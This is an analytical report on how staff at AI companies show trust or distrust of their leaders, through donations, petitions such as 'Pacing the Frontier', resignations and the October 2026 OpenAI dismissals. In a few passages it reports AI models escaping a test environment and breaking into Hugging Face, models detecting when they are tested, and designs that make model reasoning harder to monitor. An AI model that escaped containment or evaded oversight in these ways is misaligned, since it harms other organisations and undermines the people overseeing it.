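Selling and Strimling found that tech leaders were more conservative than their employees, though less conservative than leaders in other industries. Tech's gap between leaders and employees was the fourth largest of the eighteen sectors. In Kim and Jesiek's survey of 515 American engineers in autumn 2020, those in management were more conservative than those in lower positions. The respondents came from alumni associations and social media, so the size of that difference is uncertain, but its direction agrees with Selling and Strimling's Swedish result.

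Donations in the 2024 presidential campaign fit the pattern. Staff at Google's parent company gave over $2.16 million to Kamala Harris, almost 40 times what they gave Trump, according to a Fox Business story carried by the Starkville Daily News. The ratio was about 12 to one at Microsoft and nine to one at Amazon. At Meta it was 33 to one, according to ThePrint. These totals include company owners and relatives as well as staff. Elon Musk's employees gave overwhelmingly to Democrats, while Musk spent more than $75 million on Trump and other Republicans (Jones, 2024, *Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics*).

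Votes show a similar pattern, but less clearly. Riccardi notes in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (2025) that Santa Clara County, which contains most of Silicon Valley, preferred Harris to Trump by 68% to 28%. The county moved eight points towards Trump from 2020, but so did California as a whole, and the county's voters include people outside tech, such as nurses and bus drivers. Two months after the election, the heads of Google and Meta attended Trump's inauguration. This is weak evidence of their beliefs, because the head of a company that depends on government decisions has good reason to attend whoever wins.

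Party politics is only loosely connected with AI. The 2026 congressional elections are more informative because they were the first in which donors committed large sums to influence AI policy itself. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that may spend without limit on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), supports candidates it calls pro-innovation. It had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, partly from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Brockman and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million to Trump's main super PAC, Field reported in *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor* (2026).

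In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, written for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho and Waldron (2026) examined federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. They found that OpenAI employees went against their leaders' politics by giving to groups that favour regulating AI. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also both gave hundreds of thousands of dollars in support of Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate whose bill to regulate AI labs OpenAI's leaders had publicly opposed.

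Anthropic had no such split, as its staff and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to the same pro-regulation committees. Amodei gave $1 million to one of them, Public First, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Not every AI company, therefore, has a gap between its staff and executives. Selection probably explains much of the difference, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built the new company's reputation on safety, which gives people who share that concern a reason to apply there.

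Political donations are stronger evidence of people's views than survey answers, but few people donate. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, an average of over $12,500 per donor, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Those figures imply only about 70 donors.

US law also bars foreigners from donating unless they are permanent residents, and about 40% of Silicon Valley's tech workers were born abroad. Many AI researchers are therefore missing from the filings, regardless of their politics. The filings do show that some well-paid people at OpenAI disagree with the company's president strongly enough to donate money. The Brockmans' $25 million, however, was about 28 times the total Transformer had counted for Anthropic's entire staff.

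### What developers say they would build

When staff and executives disagree, it matters whose values end up in the product. Selling thinks the staff's do, and in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Why AI is so alert to racism* gives ChatGPT's alertness to racism and sexism as an example. But an executive with no politics would also want a chatbot that doesn't insult customers, so the example doesn't show whose values ended up in the product.

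In a survey for *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025), 81% of software developers said that the "personal beliefs and values" of the chief executive or founder shaped the products they worked on "a great deal" or "a fair amount", the top two answers. Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers. The polling firm RIWI surveyed the 421 developers by smartphone in mid-2024, in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area. They were software developers of all kinds, 78% were men, and 60% worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees.

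Miklian and Hoelscher take this as a sign that executives' political power is becoming concentrated through the products. The survey question is too broad to fully support that, because a founder's beliefs and values include things like a love of simple design or a dislike of advertising, and a developer with either in mind could truthfully answer "a great deal". Developers also weren't asked whether the influence is good. Their answers are impressions, and some in large firms may rest on news coverage of the chief executive. The figure was 85% in large firms and 78% in small start-ups, although start-up developers are the ones likely to sit near the founder and see decisions being made.

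Developers were also asked what they would do if they "felt pressure to restrict certain human freedoms or liberties" at work, for example through a request for "a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens". Miklian and Hoelscher report that 74% would still build the feature and 26% would refuse or escalate the issue.

Many of these developers can evidently recognise an ethical problem in their work. In the same survey, 78% agreed that technology can undermine democratic ideals without anyone intending it, and over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. They say they lack the will or the freedom to act on such problems, and better ethical judgement would not give them either.

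Still, the 74% is weaker evidence than it appears. "Could be used to surveil citizens" describes many ordinary features, including login records, door cameras and fraud checks, and a developer who agrees to build one of those has not necessarily agreed to oppress anybody. One of the possible answers was "I would do it without significant objection", which suggests that the 74% also includes people who would object and then comply. Someone who would "escalate" might tell a manager, hear that the lawyers have approved the feature, and build it the next day, so some people in the two groups might act in much the same way.

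Another problem is that the sample was not random. Miklian and Hoelscher acknowledge this and say readers should treat the results as exploratory, but they give no response rate. Over half of respondents at social media and advertising companies said they would build the feature without significant objection, a higher rate than elsewhere. People in business software and education were more inclined to resist. A sample with more people from social media and advertising would have produced a higher overall figure, and nobody knows how employees of frontier labs would compare.

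The usual worry about hypothetical answers is that people flatter themselves. Here that would mean claiming they would refuse, so vanity is unlikely to have inflated the 74% and may have lowered it. Real requests are also less explicit than the survey question, because they don't mention restricting human liberties. A developer might be asked to keep location records for 90 days instead of 30, and would have to notice what that makes possible before considering whether to refuse.

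Other features of real life make resistance more likely. In the survey question, each developer faced the request alone, and people who would comply alone may refuse if their whole team does. Real requests can also be far more objectionable than a dual-use security feature. Of the AI researchers surveyed in 2019, 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, over lethal autonomous weapons. That figure and the 26% come from different groups and different dilemmas, so they can't be combined into a general rate of refusal.

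Miklian and Hoelscher also asked developers in their questionnaire whether an employer had ever pressured them to build a feature in a way that might restrict people's rights and, if so, how they had responded. The paper gives no figures for the answers. Those figures would be more useful than the 74%, because they would concern real requests from employers, which developers had to answer with their jobs at stake.

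## Petitions and collective protest by AI company staff

Petitions are evidence of what staff do when they disagree with an employer or a government, rather than what they say they would do. The table covers five letters from AI company staff, two of which arose from the same dispute with the Pentagon.

| Letter | Demand | Signatures | Share of staff | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven petition, 2018 | Google should leave a Pentagon drone-footage project | Thousands | Perhaps 5% of Google's parent company | Google did not renew the contract |
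| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | The board should resign and reinstate Sam Altman | Over 730 | About 95% of OpenAI | Altman returned after five days |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse two military uses of AI | Nearly 900 by 10 March | About 0.4% of the two companies | OpenAI made a Pentagon deal within days, Google in April |
| Letter to Sundar Pichai, April 2026 | Google should refuse classified military work | About 600, later about 1,000 | 0.3% to 0.5% of Google's parent company | Google signed the deal within about a day |
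| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government should back tools for slowing AI development | 1,134 at launch | About 4% of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

The shares depend heavily on who is counted as a potential signer. Google's parent, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees in 2025, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and many of them do work unrelated to AI. DeepMind has about 10,000. If everyone who signed the April letter had worked at DeepMind, 6% of its staff would have signed, compared with 0.3% of Alphabet's. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that some signers worked in Google's cloud business and other divisions, so DeepMind's share was between those two figures.

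### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) puts the number of Maven signatures in the "thousands" but gives no exact count. Four thousand signatories would have been about 5% of the roughly 85,000 people Alphabet then employed. Google's leaders resisted at first, several employees resigned, and the company then let the contract run out.

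Amazon and Microsoft took over the work of analysing drone footage for the military, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Staff who wanted no part in the work got their wish, but the military continued to use AI in this way, which some had wanted to stop.

Google's pledge after the protest ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms, but the company removed it from its website in February 2025, less than seven years later. Employees who stayed in 2018 because of the pledge were trusting that Google's motives would last. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the protest, which made it harder for staff to organise.

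### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as its chairman. The board governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and was supposed to put the non-profit's mission ahead of investors' returns. Over 730 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men, according to Allwork.Space's *Employee Power Play Puts Altman, Brockman Back at the Helm of OpenAI* (2023). Neuron Makers' *Five days* puts OpenAI's total staff at about 770.

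Staff therefore sided with an executive against the board that oversaw him. Their signatures are weaker evidence of trust in Altman than they seem, because staff had other reasons to sign. They wrote that the board was "not capable of overseeing OpenAI", and someone could agree with that complaint about competence while having doubts about Altman. They also had a financial motive. Investors had valued OpenAI at $90 billion, and staff with a stake in the company stood to lose a great deal if it fell apart. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* concludes that the vast majority of employees preferred to work at a more traditional startup.

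The threat to leave was also less risky than it sounds, because staff could expect to keep their colleagues, their boss and a salary. Hours before The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* reported the letter, Microsoft's chief executive had announced that Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI staff would join Microsoft.

Peer pressure probably mattered too. The number of signatures passed 500, then 650, then 700 as the letter circulated. By the time it reached 650, fewer than one in six employees had not signed. Brockman later recalled employees packing into backyards around the Bay Area to hear speeches about what to do next, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. When 95% of a company signs a letter, refusing can take more courage than signing, so a majority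 that large might be weaker evidence of individual beliefs than a smaller one.

### The Pentagon letters of 2026

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, the Trump administration cancelled the company's government contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a designation it had previously used only for foreign companies. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Staff at both companies responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to refuse, as Anthropic had, to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight.

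The signatories thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote, and they meant the letter to make those positions known. A chief executive who is willing to refuse a contract but fears that a rival will take it has more reason to hold out if the rival's staff are publicly demanding that their company refuse too.

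By 28 February, 573 people at Google and 93 at OpenAI had signed the joint letter, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. The organisers verified where signatories worked but let them withhold their names from the public. About half had chosen to be named when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* appeared. The others presumably saw some risk in being identified, although they were only asking their employers to match a competitor's public position.

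More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on Gemini, Google's main AI model, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported that worker groups at Google, Microsoft and Amazon went further and also wanted their employers to disclose contracts with immigration agencies.

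Dean joined more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees in filing a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. They warned that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. Someone with no objection to military AI could have signed the brief, so it is better evidence of distrust in the administration than in the armed forces.

Staff at OpenAI and Google got different results. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Fortune that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to rule out certain kinds of domestic surveillance.

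Google made no such concession, although more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the April letter. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the company agreed to "any lawful government purpose" and to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Google did keep some limits. In February it had left a $100 million drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. But the company ran that review itself, and its staff had no comparable say over the classified contract.

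### Pacing the Frontier

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026) was addressed to a government rather than an employer. Its signatories wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that the world had no way to slow it deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to do so, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

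A week before the open letter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. On the first evening, the signatories made up 9.8% of the staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Andrew Trask calculated these shares from LinkedIn headcounts, and thezvi quotes him in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

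Staff at most of these companies could sign the letter safely, and it was hardly a protest against management. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

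The signatories' complaint was about competition. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties would both be better off cooperating, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Suppose two labs would both prefer to move slowly and carefully together, but either would lose its customers and best staff if it slowed down alone. Both will go fast, even if their chief executives are honest and worried. An employee can therefore trust their own company's leaders completely and still want an outside body to decide how fast the labs go.

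The US government was an awkward choice for that role. It had blacklisted Anthropic a few months earlier. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), it had since forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay a release, with few rules or explanations. Amodei, whose company had been affected most, signed anyway. People sometimes ask institutions they distrust for help when nobody else has the power to provide it. Some experts compare the tools in question to nuclear arms control, which depends on inspection because the parties don't trust each other.

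*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in September Amodei called on AI companies to slow their release of more powerful systems, and that the leaders of other large AI companies joined him. This is weak evidence that staff persuaded their bosses, since Amodei had signed in July and OpenAI had helped with the wording.

### Trust in one institution and not another

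Staff evidently trust some of those above them more than others. Google employees who distrusted the Pentagon still thought it worth appealing to their chief executive. OpenAI's staff backed Altman against his board in 2023, but some of them opposed his Pentagon deal in 2026.

OpenAI grew from about 770 people to more than 10,000 between the two letters, so fewer than 8% of its staff in 2026 could have been there for the first. Any loss of faith in Altman among the staff may therefore be due more to new hires than to employees changing their minds. The letters were also about different things. An employee might think Altman the best person to run OpenAI and still not want him to decide alone what the military may do with its models.

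### Where staff get their leverage

The Google letters failed, but staff at frontier labs have won other arguments. Curi attributes their influence mainly to scarcity. The labs can't improve their models without a small number of highly specialised researchers, and rivals will hire any who leave. Some also have favourable vesting schedules, which set when they fully own their shares, so leaving costs them less than it would cost most employees. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

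The labs also let researchers post freely on X, where they criticise rivals and sometimes their own employers. This is unusual in a large company, and executives can't easily keep a disagreement private as a result. The freedom has limits. On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

OpenAI's policy has moved in the direction these researchers wanted. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits of AI companies. Employees say they helped push it from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

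The dispute over Brockman's political donations is the best documented example. According to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. Researchers openly criticised the group. OpenAI distanced itself from the group in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* and said that employees, including Brockman, spoke only for themselves when they donated.

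The statement satisfied some critics. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, welcomed it, though Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* pointed out that it omitted the role of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, in setting up the group. In July, news broke that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). By the end of September, Brockman had told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million.

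In *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, Lovely (2026) credits the staff with Brockman's decision to back out of the donation, based on internal messages. Brockman said he backed out because the matter had become "so much of a distraction", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. He might have meant a distraction inside the company, in the press, or both.

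Executives may have been changing course anyway. Sources close to the companies told Curi that leaders had adapted to a growing political backlash and to closer scrutiny after safety incidents. Leaders had come to see some regulation as inevitable, the sources said, so it made sense to help write it. An OpenAI spokesperson offered a third explanation, saying the company's positions follow from how quickly its technology is advancing. Any of the three would explain the companies' support for these bills.

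Staff at both OpenAI and Google objected to their companies' Pentagon contracts. OpenAI renegotiated after boycotts and wide criticism, while Google, whose deal got much less public attention, kept its terms. This suggests that staff are most effective when customers or politicians are pushing the same way. The comparison is rough, though, because the companies also differ in size, and losing 50 researchers would hurt OpenAI more than Alphabet. The effect of the 2023 letter is also hard to isolate, because OpenAI's investors were pressing the board to bring Altman back too.

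The Project Maven protest is still the best evidence that staff can change a company's decisions largely on their own, but the conditions that helped them have since weakened. Laura Nolan said that layoffs and cost-cutting had reduced technology workers' bargaining power, and that companies now hope AI can replace some engineers. If so, bargaining power is becoming concentrated among the few people a lab can't yet replace. Their views on military contracts or regulation may differ from those of the engineers who have lost it.

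### From signatures to beliefs

Staff may not sign a letter because they fear reprisals or because they don't know it exists. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some colleagues had never heard of the April letter, because Google had not announced internally that it was negotiating with the Pentagon.

*Pacing the Frontier* gives some idea of how many people fail to sign for reasons unrelated to fear. At Anthropic, the chief executive had signed and the company approved, yet about 90% of employees had not signed by the first evening, and few of them can have been afraid of annoying management. Some were probably busy, some disagreed, and some may have thought that a statement about AI research was not their business. At OpenAI, 3.3% of employees signed this company-approved letter, compared with about 1% for "We Will Not Be Divided" after its first few days. That 1% looks more substantial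 given that a letter carrying almost no risk drew fewer than four times as many signatures.

A signature also shows agreement only with a letter's text. The organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* chose words that people with very different views could accept. One supporter of the letter, thezvi, thinks its ambiguity was deliberate and that far fewer people would have signed if it had used the word "stop". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, complained that the letter's phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity.

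The signatories expressed a wide range of views in their comments. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. The letter therefore doesn't show that 1,100 insiders fear extinction, or that they don't want a pause.

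OpenAI is expected to list on the stock market, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), and many employees stand to gain from their shares. Owning shares may have more effect on whether employees become worried about the company than on whether worried employees sign a petition. It is more comfortable to believe that the company making you rich is also doing good, whereas one more signature hardly affects the share price. It is impossible to tell from signatures how common this is.

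Acts that require more sacrifice are better evidence of what people believe. The seven OpenAI donors gave more than $30,000 each on average to oppose their company president's political group. Biddle reported that Sofia Liguori stopped work the day after Google announced its Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday, and later gave up her job. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) describes how a Google director had already resigned in June over the military contracts.

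### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the rules that govern it written for its own benefit. When the heads and staff of the leading AI companies ask for government involvement, critics suspect that they want rules that protect their lead. *Pacing the Frontier* is open to this suspicion because OpenAI helped with the wording. Days before it appeared, AI companies had published a letter in favour of open models, which anyone can download and modify. In a broader criticism, *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) argues that both letters point towards the same future, in which corporate power remains intact.

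The signatories' defenders can reply that the letter concerns the most advanced models, so any slowdown would fall first on the companies whose staff signed it. Whether that would hurt those companies depends on the rule. Suppose one lab's best model scores 100 on a capability measure and a rival's scores 80. If a regulator lets each improve by five points a year, the leader keeps its 20-point advantage indefinitely. If the regulator instead caps every model at 105, the rival can catch up. The signatories didn't choose between these kinds of rule, so readers can't tell from the letter whom a slowdown would benefit.

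The companies' interests also conflict. As Willison noted, Anthropic did not sign the letter in favour of open models and wants action against companies that copy its models by training on their output. Other labs whose staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* had just championed openness. One regulation is unlikely to serve them all equally well. The charge is also less convincing against employees such as Carroll, who is willing to consider an indefinite ban on his employer's main business, than against a chief executive who expects to be consulted on the rules.

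Even a self-interested request can be justified. OpenAI's models broke into another company, which is a reason to want better controls no matter who profits from them. Suspicion of regulatory capture is a better reason to keep the companies from designing the controls than to have no controls.

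## Internal dissent, whistleblowing and dismissals

An employee who signs a petition shares the risk with colleagues and rarely reveals confidential information. Someone who learns of a specific danger, such as a skipped safety test, may have to act alone and rely on confidential information. They can raise the problem inside the company, resign, report it to a regulator or make it public.

Employees who raise a problem inside the company have to trust managers to fix it and not to punish the person who found it. Those who go to a regulator have to trust officials to understand the report, act on it and keep the source's name confidential. That is difficult for the many AI experts who doubt the government can regulate AI effectively. Employees who go public have to trust journalists, and they usually give up most legal protection. Resigning requires the least trust, but people who resign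 can no longer see the problem or help to fix it.

Many whistleblowers report a problem through more than one channel. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined well-known cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider.

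### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign a broad secrecy and non-disparagement agreement or lose shares they had already earned, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The agreement barred anyone who signed from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their life, even on the basis of public facts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign OpenAI's agreement and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop them. The agreements make it harder to judge what people who left earlier thought of the company, because outsiders can't tell whether those who stayed silent were content or had signed.

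In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, whereas the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. This would have let an employee who distrusted the board or the government report to one of the others.

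Lawyers for the OpenAI staff also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, arguing that the agreements broke its rules. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to stop staff from talking to regulators. Companies can still ask for very broad secrecy agreements. LawAI notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce these against genuine whistleblowers, but an employee deciding whether to speak can't be sure that a court will refuse.

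### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

Coxon was concerned about Anthropic's future conduct and was not reporting misconduct. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but said, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." That is mainly a political judgement, because it predicts how a company will behave under competition. Part of his case came from his technical work, such as his observation that models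 can now detect when someone is testing them. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, which gave him little time to learn how its leaders behave under pressure.

According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon accepted that the companies' safety work was real but thought it inadequate given the pressure they were under. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

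Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He kept shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company just as harshly. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about where competition will lead.

Unusually, some of Anthropic's own employees agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI and was not clearly on track to find one. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) counted two current employees who agreed with Coxon, and Curi later wrote of several.

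Hubinger evidently trusts Anthropic's motives but doubts that anyone there yet knows how to do the job. He also seems to trust the company not to punish him for voicing that doubt. Coxon saw a similar danger and left. An employee's decision to stay is therefore weak evidence that they think the work is safe.

Coxon also wrote that "the people building AI" believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A few endorsements aren't enough to show how common that belief is, and Hubinger's estimate covered a longer period. Politicians took up the claim anyway. Fortune reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause AI development, wrote that even AI's builders admitted it could endanger humanity. The speaker of New York's city council invited Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York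 City hearing* (2026).

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). A week later the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in which each gave a different account.

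Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak said the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. The letter's explanation is that OpenAI was still writing its rules for such investigations during this one, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

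Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check it for signs of misbehaviour, but some new designs could make this checking harder. Balesni says that board members and senior executives knew about the work, and that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

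Wang had coined the term "pacing", which *Pacing the Frontier* made popular. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three denied being the source of a leak to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had damaged their own efforts to limit such designs.

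OpenAI replied on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and gave their handling of information as its reason. Korbak and Balesni acknowledge that they dealt extensively with outsiders, and Wang acknowledges that she opened an email not meant for her. The two sides disagree about whether this conduct broke the rules, whether the rules were clear enough, and what OpenAI's motive was. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The joint letter is more careful. Its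 main complaints are about unclear rules and frightened colleagues.

In its statements, OpenAI did not identify the information or describe what each person had done with it, so outsiders could not check the company's account. Employers may have good legal reasons to keep such details private. The researchers' account is more specific, but they have reputations to defend, and much of it would need to be confirmed by METR and the executives they mention.

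The timing of a dismissal is also weak evidence of retaliation. Raising concerns is a large part of a safety researcher's job, so almost any dismissal of one will come soon after a complaint. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove retaliation.

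It would be more revealing to compare how OpenAI treats other staff, for example a sales engineer who sends a customer equally sensitive material without permission. If OpenAI dismissed that person too, its explanation of the October dismissals would be more credible, whereas a warning would make Balesni's explanation more credible. OpenAI holds the records needed for this comparison.

The dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to outside evaluators even if OpenAI was entirely right. Staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what to avoid, so their safest response is to say less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with external safety organisations, which it could do without admitting fault. They also urged the company to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access.

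### Whether staff trust the reporting channels

A company can reduce the need for leaks by giving staff an internal reporting system that they know about and trust. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in Berlin, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier labs. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a "large share" of them did not know about their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it, but it gives no figure.

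Some interviewees suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the reporting system was a trap. One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", and another felt uncomfortable even asking about the reporting procedures. A former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took whistleblowing training. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues, so these interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

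AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns staff have, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies respond. Respondents need not name their employer, and the survey includes questions about details only insiders would know, to keep out impostors. AIWI has promised a report, but no results seem to be public yet. The results would help fill the large gap in evidence about trust inside frontier labs if enough people outside the most disaffected groups take part.

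The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared AI companies' whistleblowing systems in its summer 2025 safety index and called on all of them to publish their policies. AIWI made the same demand, but its *Inside AI #16* (2025) acknowledges that AIWI had contributed to the institute's research, so the two organisations' findings are not independent. When AIWI launched its campaign in July 2025, five of the six companies it targeted had published no policy, according to *Call on AI Companies*.

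Outside ratings also depend heavily on what the companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven reviewers graded companies for the July 2026 edition of the institute's index largely on public documents, supplemented by a questionnaire that only five of the nine companies completed. Such a rating can show that a company has a policy with the right commitments, but not whether employees believe those commitments.

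OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. Transformer found that the policy offered few specific guarantees. Reports also went through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute. Anthropic published its policy about a year later, and The Information reports that OpenAI has since updated its own.

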